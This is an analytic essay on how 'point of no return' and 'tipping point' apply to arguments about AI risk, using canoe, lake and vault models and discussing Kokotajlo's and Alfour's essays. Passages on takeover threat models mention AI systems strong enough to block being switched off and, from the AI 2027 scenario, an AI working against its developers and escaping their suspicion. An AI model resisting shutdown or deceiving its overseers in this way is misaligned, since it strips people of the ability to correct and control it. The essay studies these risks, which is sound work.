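# Points of No Return and Tipping Points in Arguments About AI Risk

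## Two kinds of threshold

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often involve a moment after which nobody can put things right. People who make these arguments fear that AI systems more capable than humans could kill everyone, or take over so many human decisions that people never regain control, and that the chance to prevent this would end some time before the disaster itself. Two terms are common in descriptions of such a moment. A *point of no return* is the last moment at which a named group, with the actions available to it, can still bring about or prevent a named outcome. A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a system's reinforcing feedbacks outweigh its stabilising ones, so that the system moves by itself to a different, persistent state.

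The definitions of "point of no return" and "tipping point" have little in common, although people use the phrases almost interchangeably in ordinary speech. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo dates a takeover to the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which could come well before any machine holds political power. Applying this definition requires saying who those people are and what they can do. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a 2026 synthesis by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues of work on climate, ecosystems and societies, identifies a tipping point by self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, so one has to find out how a system responds to a push.

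### A canoe above a waterfall

A canoe is on a river that runs through a gorge with sheer walls, so it can land only at a jetty at the top. At x metres downstream of the jetty, the current runs at 1 + x/100 metres per second. The speed is 1 m/s at the jetty, 2 m/s after 100 m, and 6 m/s at 500 m, where the river goes over a waterfall. The canoe's position x is the *state* of this system, meaning the quantity that changes over time and is needed to predict what happens next.

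If the paddler drives the canoe upstream at u metres per second, its position changes at the rate

dx/dt = 1 + x/100 − u

and the canoe hangs still where x = 100(u − 1). For a paddler who can manage 3 m/s, that is at 200 m. Anywhere above the mark the paddler can get back to the jetty, and anywhere below it the paddler is lost. For someone who can manage 4 m/s the mark is at 300 m. For a boat with a 7 m/s motor the formula gives 600 m, which is beyond the falls, so the motorboat is never lost before the edge.

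The river does not change abruptly at 200 m. The current is 2.99 m/s a metre above the mark and 3.01 m/s a metre below it. The river does have a reinforcing feedback, meaning a change that causes more change in the same direction, because the further the canoe drifts, the faster it drifts. But this feedback is as strong at 20 m as at 200 m or 400 m. The position of the mark depends on how fast the current is compared with how fast the paddler can paddle. If the paddler tires and can manage only 2 m/s, the mark moves up to 100 m, and a canoe at 150 m can no longer be saved, although the river is the same. If friends string a rope across the gorge at 400 m, low enough to grab, the mark moves down to 400 m. The actions a group could take from a given moment are its *option set*, and a point of no return depends on the option set as much as on the place.

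Crossing the mark may not feel like much, either. At 210 m, the 3 m/s paddler drifts backwards at ten centimetres a second even when paddling flat out. The canoe goes over the falls 5 minutes and 40 seconds later, so dating the loss to that moment would put it nearly six minutes too late.

So far the paddler has acted at once. In practice there is a *response time*, the time between when a danger first becomes detectable and when a countermeasure takes effect. Suppose the paddler takes 30 seconds to hear the falls, wake up and get to full speed, while the canoe drifts into faster water.

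| Top speed of the boat | Last point for acting at once | Last point for hearing the falls, with a 30-second response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 200 m | 122 m |
| 4 m/s | 300 m | 196 m |
| 7 m/s | 500 m (the edge) | 344 m |

Although the motorboat can outrun the current everywhere on the river, a crew that needs half a minute to start the engine has a point of no return more than 150 m above the falls.

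A canoe with nobody paddling will drift from anywhere on these 500 m into the pool under the falls and stay there. The pool is a *stable state*, one to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The whole stretch of river lies in the pool's *basin of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the system, left alone, settles into that stable state. A paddler at 50 m is therefore deep inside the basin of attraction of a disaster, but is in no danger while awake and able to paddle. Because the basin is defined by what happens when nobody paddles, it can't be used to work out when the paddler must turn round.

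Earth system researchers have used almost the same analogy. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) compares humanity to people in a boat. The current stands for what the climate and the economy do by themselves, rowing stands for deliberate policy, and the rapids begin where nobody can row back. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) replaces the boat with ducklings and uses a term from control theory, *capture basin*, for the set of all states from which some available course of action can still reach a chosen target. If the target is the jetty, the capture basin of the 3 m/s paddler is the stretch upstream of the 200 m mark, and that of the 4 m/s paddler extends to 300 m.

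### The same canoe, loaded too high

Now put the canoe on a calm lake and stack boxes in it. The state that matters here is the angle at which the canoe leans. The boxes stay the same and only go higher, so the total weight never changes, but the centre of gravity of canoe and cargo rises. Its height is a *control parameter*, a slowly changing condition that shapes how the system behaves. (Control theorists use the term differently: for Kittel and colleagues it means the actor's own choice, which in the river would be the paddling.)

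When the boxes are low, a lean to the left makes the water push up harder on the left side of the hull, and this stabilising feedback rolls the canoe back. When the boxes are high, the same lean carries the weight out beyond the place where the water pushes up, and the lean grows. Suppose that for this hull the two effects balance when the centre of gravity is 60 cm above the bottom, and that at any lower height h, in centimetres, the canoe rights itself from leans smaller than √(80 × (60 − h)) degrees. The limit is 40 degrees when h is 40 cm, 20 degrees at 55 cm, and about 9 degrees at 59 cm. At 60 cm the basin of attraction of the upright position has shrunk to nothing, and upright is no longer a stable state. This height is a *bifurcation*, the mathematical term for a value of a control parameter at which a stable state appears, disappears or loses its stability.

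The loaded canoe has two thresholds, and people call both of them tipping points. One is in the state, which is how far the canoe leans. If the boxes are at 55 cm and a gust heels the canoe to 25 degrees, it capsizes even though the load hasn't changed. The other is in the parameter, which is the height of the boxes. If the crew stacks them past 60 cm, any ripple will capsize the canoe. A crew at 55 cm that watches only the load will think it has a safety margin of five centimetres, when the lean the canoe can survive has already halved.

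The capsized position is also stable, so moving the boxes back down to 59 cm does not right the hull. The ecologist Marten Scheffer has used a loaded canoe to make this point. As a review in American Scientist retells it, leaning out a little has no real consequences, but leaning out too far has sudden ones that are hard to undo. ABC News' *Predicting tipping points before they occur* adds that getting back into an upright, dry canoe takes far more work than falling out did.

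But a canoe with its centre of gravity above 60 cm need not capsize. A skilled crew can keep it upright by shifting their weight against every lean, much as one balances a broomstick on a palm. Whether they succeed depends, again, on how quickly they respond. If a lean doubles every two seconds with the centre of gravity at 61 cm, it doubles about every half-second at 76 cm. A crew whose corrections take half a second will manage at 61 cm but probably not at 76 cm. This crew's limit is therefore somewhere above 60 cm, and a novice crew's is lower, but the bifurcation is at 60 cm for both. While the canoe is still upright, the crew can also make it stable again by taking boxes off the top. If the boxes are nailed in place, the crew has to keep balancing for as long as they stay afloat. Heitzig and colleagues call this sort of position a backwater, where one can stay in the desirable region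 only by rowing over and over and cannot get back to a place where one can rest.

A fair objection is that this distinction depends on what counts as part of the system. If the river's equation includes flat-out paddling, 200 m does become a dividing line in the dynamics, since a canoe just above it moves upstream and a canoe just below it slides downstream. If the description of the loaded canoe includes the crew's corrections, upright at 61 cm is stable after all. Both redescriptions are legitimate, but they make the system's thresholds depend on who is in the boat. Using them therefore requires facts about the crew's strength and reflexes, which can't be learned by measuring the current or weighing the boxes.

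### Where the phrases come from

"Point of no return" began as an aviation term. Merriam-Webster, which dates its first known use to 1941, defines it first as the point in a flight beyond which the remaining fuel will not take the aircraft back to where it started, and second as a point at which turning back is impossible. Pilots can calculate where the point lies. A formula from an aircraft handbook, reproduced on the pilots' website Code7700, multiplies the fuel endurance by the ground speeds out and back, then divides by the sum of the two speeds. An aircraft with nine hours of fuel that flies out at 500 knots and would return against the wind at 400 reaches the point after 2,000 nautical miles, four hours out with five hours of fuel left. The air there is no different from the air a mile earlier, and more fuel or a change of wind would move the point.

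Passing the point of no return is usually harmless. In *Proficient Pilot*, a column for the American pilots' association AOPA, the pilot Barry Schiff complained that the phrase has no practical meaning in civil aviation, because an airliner at that point is normally much closer to its destination than to its departure airport and has no reason to go back. Schiff thinks crews should care more about the equal time point, from which going on and going back take equally long. That seems right for most flights, but aviation rules still use the point of no return when there are few places to land. Under the CAA's *AMC7 CAT.OP.MPA.182 Fuel or energy scheme* (2025), guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, an operator flying to an isolated aerodrome should calculate a point of no return and include it in the flight plan. For a jet, an isolated aerodrome is roughly one from which reaching the nearest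 alternative would take more than two hours' fuel, including the reserve. The two positions are compatible if we specify which outcome is no longer possible. An aircraft over the Pacific that can no longer return to San Francisco can still land safely in Honolulu, so it has lost an option without being in danger.

"Tipping point" has a longer and uglier history. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* quotes a literal use from 1894, in a newspaper report of strikers heaving a car up almost to its tipping point. Figurative uses go back at least to 1905, and Mullins (2024) collected several up to 1955 in *tipping point*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The phrase became common through research on housing segregation in American cities. In Scientific American, the political scientist Morton Grodzins (1957) used "tip point" for the share of Black residents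 above which white residents began to leave a neighbourhood. The share varied from place to place, but the change rarely stopped once it had begun. Grodzins reported that researchers had found no Chicago neighbourhood with between 25 and 75 per cent non-white residents where the turnover stopped between 1940 and 1950.

Grodzins also described how people tried to prevent tipping. Quaker developers near Philadelphia capped the share of Black buyers, which kept their communities below the threshold but denied homes to the families they turned away. Education and community organising could raise the threshold, though in Grodzins's account they had not yet stopped neighbourhoods from eventually tipping. So the idea of tipping included human action from the start, as a separate question from whether a threshold existed.

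Researchers still dispute whether the tipping point in neighbourhood segregation existed. The economist Thomas Schelling formally modelled the idea in 1971, and two later studies tested it on American census data from 1970 to 2000. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* reports tipping-like behaviour in most cities, with thresholds between 5 and 20 per cent minority share. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, concluded that Schelling's model largely fails, because more white residents left areas with a high initial white share than left mixed ones. Three decades of census data have not settled the case that popularised the phrase "tipping point", so claims to have found tipping points elsewhere deserve some caution.

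The phrase then spread beyond housing. Glazer's *Consumer Contagions* recounts how the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's 1996 *New Yorker* article about the fall in New York's crime rate grew into the bestselling book *The Tipping Point* (2000). According to Quanta Magazine's *The Math of Catastrophe*, the climate scientist Tim Lenton borrowed the term from Gladwell in 2008 as a more evocative word than "bifurcation", a concept that goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré in 1885. Scientists now use "tipping point" both loosely, for any large and sudden change with a small cause, and technically, for an irreversible bifurcation.

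The meanings of the two phrases have begun to merge. Merriam-Webster gives today's most common sense of "tipping point" as "a critical juncture at which unstoppable change takes place". Whether a change is unstoppable depends on what people can do, so a bifurcation alone does not make it so, as the crew balancing at 61 cm shows. The 3 m/s paddler at 210 m faces a change they cannot stop, although nothing in the river has tipped. In arguments about AI, then, evidence of self-reinforcing change does not by itself settle whether anyone can still act, and evidence that people are running out of ways to act does not settle whether the system they are trying to steer is stable.

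## The point of no return as a loss of influence

Daniel Kokotajlo set out this view in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an October 2020 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk. It is for people planning careers in AI safety who want to know how many years they have. Kokotajlo thinks they should count to the day when they can no longer reduce the risk much. That day might come years before the more obvious events to count to, such as an AI seizing political control, the world economy doubling in four years, or the deployment of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can).

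Suppose someone starts a six-year doctorate in 2026, the last real chance to prevent an AI takeover is in 2030, and the takeover happens in 2035. They would graduate in 2032, three years before the takeover but two years too late to help prevent it.

Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late while humans still hold all the political power. In one, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated because nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend, which is called aligning it. Competitors will soon build and release their own version, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only the laboratory's AI could oppose theirs, and it is just as unsafe. It is therefore already too late to prevent an AI takeover, although the takeover might take years.

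In another example the AIs are weak and narrow, but businesses throughout the economy use them. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money is at stake that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. The people worried about AI wish they had built a movement earlier, when there was less opposition. In the remaining example AI is even less capable. It is good at persuasion and not much else, and factions with more money and data have used it to make public debate so tribal that no government will take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, the safety community has fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth. This last possibility is like the paddler getting tired, because the group's options shrink when the group changes.

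These examples assume what they are meant to illustrate, since each stipulates that nothing will work any more. But the canoe example's point about response times supports them. If persuading governments takes three years and negotiating a treaty takes another two, people who rely on a treaty must start at least five years before the disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, reasons the same way about existential risks, and gives the example of climate change, whose effects arrive long after their causes. He recommends thinking about when people can act instead of when the event happens.

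I find no good objection to the argument that the point of no return comes before the harm, but it doesn't establish how long before. If a countermeasure takes an afternoon to work, people can start it as late as an afternoon before the harm. Kokotajlo also admits that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that it may have started fading years ago.

### How strong is the net?

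A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that prevention has to come before the event, but argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions and so shouldn't be treated as a fact about the world. The commenter used the example of a falling ball and a net.

Suppose somebody drops a ball from a tower 100 metres high. Ignoring air resistance, its speed after t seconds is 9.8t metres per second, and it hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds. A net that holds a ball at up to 20 m/s is useless after 20/9.8 = 2.04 seconds. A net that holds a ball at up to 30 m/s works until 3.06 seconds, and one rated for 45 m/s works all the way down, because the ball never gets that fast. (The commenter gave the net's limit as a force. But the force of gravity on the ball stays the same as it falls, so a limit on speed makes the example work.)

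The commenter added that it would be odd to use the date of the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, since the date depends on the net. Suppose the 20 m/s net is at hand and the 30 m/s net takes 2.5 seconds to fetch. Someone who has calculated from the weaker net that it will be too late after 2.04 seconds won't fetch the stronger one, which would have arrived with half a second to spare. The same problem matters for Kokotajlo's career advice. If the 2030 deadline in the doctorate example assumes today's safety techniques, a student who finds a better technique by 2032 might still be in time. The deadline for a long plan needs to be calculated on the assumption that the plan succeeds.

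In the same discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that the point is relative to a group and its knowledge, and replied that the essay had made this fairly clear by defining the point through what "we" can do. The commenter still objected that influence in the real world is so complicated that there is probably no identifiable moment when everything went wrong. The commenter argued that a pessimist about alignment should think most of the influence has already been lost, through events such as the founding of OpenAI or the mathematician Norbert Wiener's failure to drop everything to work on the problem in 1960. On this view, the point of no return can't be given a single date, as an AI takeover could be, because a takeover would be a physical event.

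Kokotajlo answered that the essay meant a loss relative to the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when what little they have left mostly dries up. This deals with the objection about Wiener, but if influence fades steadily, the point of no return stays equally far away however little influence remains. Suppose influence halves every three years and "mostly dries up" means falling below a tenth of its present level, which takes about ten years. Anyone who asks in 2020 will get the answer 2030, and anyone who asks in 2025 will get 2035. Choosing a baseline year and keeping to it fixes this.

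I think the usefulness of a single date depends mostly on how steep the decline is. Suppose people's best chance of a good outcome falls steadily from 80 to 5 per cent. If this takes 15 years, the chance drops below 50 per cent after six years and below 20 per cent after twelve, so two people who disagree only about which of these cut-offs to use will give dates six years apart. If it takes 15 weeks, their dates will be six weeks apart, which makes hardly any difference to a career plan.

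Influence may not decline steadily, or at all. Another reader of the essay pointed out that people may be less able to steer as time passes, but they will also know more about what they are steering towards. Early on, they may have many options and no idea which of them would help. Kokotajlo also seems to have become dissatisfied with the term, since a follow-up from September 2022 is titled *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR is short for "point of no return").

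### Odds and influence

Two quantities make the idea precise. Let V(t) be the chance of a good outcome if, from time t on, the group follows the best policy available to it. A *policy* here is a rule for what to do in each situation that might come up. Let B(t) be the chance of a good outcome by default, if the group makes no special effort. There are then two natural definitions:

- The *odds-based* point of no return is the last time at which V(t) is at least p, for some chosen probability p.
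- The *influence-based* point of no return is the last time at which V(t) − B(t) is at least m, for some chosen margin m.

To see how V(t) behaves, suppose a vault will seal itself for good at midnight unless a guard types in a four-digit code. The guard doesn't know the code, and each attempt takes three seconds. Trying all 10,000 codes would take 30,000 seconds, so with s seconds left, the guard's chance of finding the code in time is s/30,000.

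| Chosen probability p | Last time to start |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15:40 |
| 50% | 19:50 |
| 10% | 23:10 |
| 1% | 23:55 |

A guard who knows the code can start three seconds before midnight.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay noted that if "could" is taken literally enough, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always sit down and type in the source code of a safe AI. In the vault example, the ignorant guard could also always type the right code, but has no way to tell which code that is. V(t) should therefore count only policies that a group can find and follow with the knowledge it has or can get in time.

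In the vault B(t) is zero, so odds and influence are the same. Elsewhere they come apart, as in these made-up cases with p at 50 per cent and m at 10 percentage points:

| Situation | Best policy, V | Default, B | Influence, V − B | Are the odds at least 50%? | Is the influence at least 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly safe anyway | 99% | 98% | 1 point | Yes | No |
| Long odds | 30% | 5% | 25 points | No | Yes |
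| Nearly lost | 3% | 2% | 1 point | No | No |

The essay's opening definition is based on influence, specifically on losing the ability to reduce risk significantly. Read literally, it would also count the nearly safe case as an "AI takeover", because there is hardly any risk left to reduce. Doctors, for example, can do very little to lower anyone's risk of catching smallpox from a neighbour, because the disease is gone. Kokotajlo plainly had only the bad case in mind, so the influence-based definition must also require that V is low.

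The long-odds case is a problem for the odds-based definition. A group that treats 50 per cent as its cut-off will conclude that it is too late, although it could still make a good outcome six times as likely as it would otherwise be. Influence is the better guide to whether to keep working, though the odds are more useful for judging how much danger one is in.

The words "last time" also create a difficulty, because nobody can be sure that a crossing was the last one unless V has fallen to zero. If the cut-off is a 50 per cent chance of success and the best policy now gives 30 per cent, the chance of getting back to the cut-off can be as high as 60 per cent, because 60 per cent of 50 per cent is 30 per cent. So a group that has dropped below its cut-off may be more likely than not to get back to it, through luck or a discovery.

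### Ducklings on a river

When chance plays no part, V(t) is either 0 or 1, and the choice of p no longer matters. Viability theory, a branch of control theory, deals with this case. Its two main concepts are the capture basin, which the canoe example introduced, and the *viability kernel* of a region, which is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system inside that region forever.

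Kittel and colleagues illustrate both with a drawing of ducklings on a river. The waters on the left have food and nesting places, and the waters on the right are full of predators. A duckling in the nest can stay there without effort. Anywhere else it drifts downstream unless it swims, and once it has gone down a waterfall it can't swim back up.

The odds-based point of no return is the moment when a duckling leaves one of these sets. The relevant set is the nest's capture basin if the good outcome is to reach the nest, and the viability kernel of the good waters if the good outcome is never to leave them. A duckling in the backwater, where it can hold its place by swimming but can't get home, has passed the point of no return for reaching the nest but not for staying in good waters. A duckling among the predators that still has a way home has passed it for staying in good waters but not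 for reaching the nest. People who worry about AI have both kinds of goal, since they want to reach the point of having built a safe AI and to keep humans in control.

The two goals conflict in what Kittel and colleagues call a "lake", a place where a duckling can stay in good waters as long as it keeps swimming but can reach the nest only through bad waters. It has to choose between eventual safety and avoiding danger on the way. In some lakes it can put off the choice indefinitely, but in others it has a deadline, as when it is going over a waterfall that splits into two streams and has only a moment to go left or right.

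The drawing also shows why influence can vanish at both ends. If the goal is to stay in good waters forever, a duckling in the nest achieves it with or without swimming, and a duckling outside the viability kernel fails whatever it does. Swimming makes a difference only in the rest of the kernel. Kittel and colleagues find the nest mathematically by computing the viability kernel a second time with no swimming allowed.

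Requiring control to last forever creates a problem once chance is reintroduced. If even the best policy leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster every year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving all future years is zero. By that standard, humanity passed the point of no return for "humans stay in control forever" before computers existed. Anyone who applies the viability kernel to AI must therefore say how long control has to last, or argue that the yearly risk will keep falling towards zero.

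### Hard and soft points

Five years after Kokotajlo's essay, Gabriel Alfour, who writes about AI policy, proposed two points of no return in *AI Timelines and Points of no return*. The *hard* one comes when AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from switching them off. The *soft* one comes when people will not want to switch them off, for instance because the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic lives depend on them. Alfour thinks that the soft point is about as hard to recover from as the hard one, that it will probably come first, and that people who work on AI risk give it too little attention.

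One reader suggested a different marker, the moment when even the elites can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on it. The reader applied this to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, in which a company comes to suspect that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. In the bad ending, the reader puts the point of no return at the moment when the overseers clear Agent-4 of suspicion. If they had never caught it, the point would have come earlier, with a routine decision such as devoting too little computing power to safety checks, and nobody present would have had any reason to think the moment important.

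The main objection to the soft point in that discussion is that political will fluctuates. There may be no will to switch AI off today and plenty in a few years, so a lack of will now doesn't make the situation irreversible. Alfour conceded that the writing had been unclear, and answered that the soft point means more than a temporary lack of interest. It comes when "everything is so captive" that hardly any independent will to govern is left.

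Dependence on AI can make a shutdown very unlikely even if public support for one never stops fluctuating. Suppose a shutdown needs the support of half the public, and support varies around an average of 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of reaching half is about 16 per cent in any one year and, if the years are independent, 82 per cent at least once in a decade. If people depend on AI so heavily that a shutdown needs 60 per cent support, the chance over a decade falls to 1.3 per cent, even though support varies as before.

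Alfour and the objector also disagree about what is still possible. Alfour thinks that a single G20 country could once have made it a priority to ban artificial superintelligence and the work leading up to it, but that this has become inconceivable. The objector easily imagined two ways this could still happen. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and commit China to that policy, threatening war if necessary. Or AI might wreck the labour market, and voters might elect a government that opposes it. The objector admitted that neither path is pleasant or certain to succeed.

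Much of this dispute comes from not naming the group whose influence is in question. A head of state has the option of a ban, while a safety researcher can at best make one slightly more likely. Whether the soft point counts as a point of no return also depends on the group. If the group is humanity as a whole, and it is able to press a switch but unwilling to, it has not reached a point of no return by the definition used here. If the group is the minority who want to press the switch, everyone else's unwillingness is an obstacle like the current in the river, and the minority can have reached a real point of no return.

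It is unclear how permanent the obstacle is. Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible One-Hit and Reversible Sustaining Causation*, call a causal relation irreversible if undoing the cause does not undo the effect. This includes effects that nothing can undo, at least in practice, such as the burning of a letter, and effects that can be undone some other way. Putting out a fire doesn't rebuild the house, but builders can. Alfour's claim that the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one requires that political will, like the letter, can't in practice be restored once lost. In the objector's scenarios it can be, as the house can, because mass unemployment or a change of mind in Beijing restores the will to act.

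I think the objector has the stronger argument so far, because Alfour's answer describes a state in which people's will cannot recover but doesn't show what would prevent recovery. Something would have to push their will back down whenever it rose. Growing dependence might do this, if each year of relying on AI left people less able to manage without it and so less willing to try. To find out whether this reinforcing feedback exists, we would have to study how a society that depends on AI responds when someone tries to withdraw it.

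## The tipping point as a change in how a system behaves

Ecologists have found a feedback that undoes attempts to restore shallow lakes. When fertiliser runs off farmland into a clear lake, algae grow and cloud the water. The murk kills the plants on the lake bed, which had competed with the algae and held the mud in place. Dead algae enrich the mud, and mud low in oxygen releases phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Abrams and colleagues note that cutting the fertiliser back to its old level is usually not enough to clear the lake. People have to cut it far below that level, or dig out the sediment.

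### A lake in one equation

A very simple equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let x be how murky the lake is, with values around −1 meaning clear and values around 1 meaning murky. Let r be the supply of nutrients, measured relative to a middling level, so it can be negative. The term x is a reinforcing feedback, because murkiness leads to more murkiness and clear water tends to stay clear. The term −x³ is a stabilising feedback that is weak when x is near zero and strong when x is far from it.

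When r is 0, the lake can rest at −1, 0 or 1, because x − x³ is zero there. To see which are stable, suppose something shifts the lake from one of these states by a small amount d. The reinforcing feedback pushes it further away at a rate d, and the stabilising feedback pushes it back at a rate 3x²d. The lake therefore returns if 3x² is more than 1, or equivalently if x is more than 1/√3 (about 0.577) from zero. So −1 and 1 are stable, and 0 is the dividing point between their basins of attraction.

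| Nutrients, r | Clear state | Dividing point | Murky state | Push that tips a clear lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | none | none | no push is enough |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 | none needed |

As r rises, the clear state and the dividing point move towards each other. They meet at x = −0.577, when r is about 0.385, and neither exists at higher values of r. Mathematicians call this a *fold bifurcation*, because a graph of the resting states against r folds back on itself there. Raising r from 0 to 0.38 moves a clear lake by only 0.37, but raising it by another 0.01 moves the lake by about 1.8, to the murky state.

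Lowering r to 0.38 again doesn't clear the lake, because the murky state still exists there and the lake is in it. The murky state disappears only when r falls to about −0.385. Someone who tipped the lake by adding 0.01 to the nutrients has to take away almost 0.78 to clear it. This is *hysteresis*, a system's failure to return to its earlier state when the change that tipped it is reversed. Two lakes with the same nutrient supply can therefore look quite different if one of them was once polluted.

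Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, use the same equation as a rough model of algae in lakes, the Greenland ice sheet and Atlantic currents. The equation gets the general shape of the behaviour right, but it can't be used to work out a real lake's threshold.

There is some experimental evidence that lakes behave like this. Quanta Magazine describes how ecologists set out to tip Peter Lake in Michigan from murky to clear. From 2008 they added largemouth bass, which eat minnows, which eat the water fleas that graze on algae. The lake stayed murky for a while, and then the algae disappeared. The ecologists' model left out the weather and every species except algae, fleas, minnows and bass. Peter Lake is one small lake that people had studied since the 1950s, so the model's success there is weak evidence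 about how well such models work for systems that nobody can experiment on.

### Level, chance and speed

In the lake equation, the lake tips when r passes a certain level. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this bifurcation-induced tipping and distinguishes it from tipping caused by noise or by a parameter changing too fast.

In *noise-induced* tipping, a random disturbance pushes the system out of its basin, as the gust did to the loaded canoe. At r = 0.38 the lake has not reached its bifurcation, but a storm that stirs up enough mud to move x by 0.11 will still tip it. The same storm would do no lasting harm at r = 0.

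*Rate-induced* tipping happens when a condition changes too fast for the system to keep up. One of the examples that Ashwin and colleagues work through is, with its constant set to 1,

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

where λ is the control parameter. At any fixed λ there is a stable state at x = −λ − 1 and a dividing point two units above it. Changing λ moves both of them but never brings them closer together, so no level of λ is a bifurcation. But x takes time to follow. If λ rises at speed v, the quantity y = x + λ changes at the rate

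dy/dt = y² − 1 + v

At a speed of 0.5, y settles at about −0.71, so x stays 0.29 behind its stable state and the system does not tip. At any speed above 1, dy/dt is positive whatever y is, so x falls further behind until it crosses the dividing point. Raising λ from 0 to 10 over 20 units of time (a speed of 0.5) therefore does not tip the system, but raising it over 5 units (a speed of 2) does, even though λ starts and ends at the same values.

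The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat north and keeps northern Europe mild, may be sensitive to the speed of warming in this way. The usual estimate is that it would begin to collapse at about 4 °C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by only 0.5 parts per million a year, and the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5 °C. When they raised it faster, the circulation collapsed at about 2 °C. They conclude that a threshold stated in degrees may not be meaningful. This result comes from one model, but it would help explain why the estimated range is so wide.

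### Feedback, threshold and persistence

Of the three properties that Abrams and colleagues look for in a tipping point, they express self-reinforcing feedback as a formula,

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

where Δx is a small change and g is the *loop gain*, meaning how much change comes back for each unit sent round the loop. If g is 0.5, a change of 1 brings back 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and the total approaches 2. If g is 0.9 the total approaches 10. If g is 1.1, the change grows with every round and has no limit until something else in the system stops it.

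In the lake equation, the gain is the reinforcing push divided by the stabilising push, which equals 1/(3x²). For a clear lake, it is 1/3 at r = 0, 0.84 at r = 0.38, and exactly 1 at the fold.

A reinforcing feedback alone therefore doesn't create a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 °C of Arctic warming melts about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and that the darker water this exposes then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If we treat these figures as a loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5, the feedback adds a lot of warming, raising an initial 1 °C to between 1.4 and 2 °C, but the warming then stops.

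Threshold behaviour means that a small further change in conditions produces a large change in the system. The threshold is rarely a single number. If the reinforcing feedback in the lake equation is a fifth weaker, so that the equation is dx/dt = r + 0.8x − x³, the clear state vanishes at r = 0.275 instead of 0.385. A lake at r = 0.3 could therefore tip because the feedback weakened, with no change in its nutrients. Plotted against nutrients and feedback strength, the threshold is a curve. With three parameters it is a surface, and Abrams and colleagues think most real thresholds are surfaces in several dimensions. Depending on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire, the Amazon rainforest might survive losing 50 per cent of its area to logging and farming or collapse after losing 20 per cent, although people often put the threshold at 40 per cent.

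Another tipping system can move the threshold too. Klose and colleagues consider a chain of lakes in which each feeds the next. If a tenth of the first lake's x is added to the second lake's nutrients, the second lake's threshold is 0.44 just before the first lake tips and falls to 0.27 once the first has turned murky. A second lake at 0.3 then tips as well, although nobody has polluted it any further.

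Persistence means that the system does not return to its earlier state by itself when the earlier conditions return. Abrams and colleagues prefer this word to "irreversibility" because outsiders may well be able to reverse the change. They count the collapse of a power grid as a tipping point, since the grid stays down until engineers repair it.

None of these definitions includes an agent, a goal or an available action, so one can say that a neighbourhood or a lake has tipped without knowing what anybody wanted or could have done. In the equations of Ashwin and colleagues, λ is an input, and the system responds the same way whether a government or a volcano changes it. People can be part of a tipping system, as the white residents in Grodzins's neighbourhoods were, but they belong to it because their behaviour feeds back on itself.

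Abrams and colleagues do take human options into account when they grade how persistent a change is, from "effectively irreversible" to "reversible with intervention". They put the collapse of an ice sheet in the top grade partly because nobody has the technology to rebuild one. Inventing that technology would change the grade without changing the physics of ice. The grades therefore measure something close to a point of no return, and a reader who sees "irreversible" in this literature has to check whether it describes how the system behaves or what people can do about it.

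### The dispute over the term

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, think climate researchers should stop organising their work around tipping points. One of their complaints is that researchers have applied the idea to things with little in common, such as Atlantic currents, the Amazon, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Even within the climate system the examples differ. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but not abrupt by human standards. Arctic summer sea ice seems to shrink in proportion to warming, and Kopp and colleagues say this loss is neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

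The disagreement with Abrams and colleagues over sea ice is smaller than it looks, because both groups doubt that sea ice has a tipping point. A loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5 amplifies the warming, but the amplified warming is still proportional to its cause.

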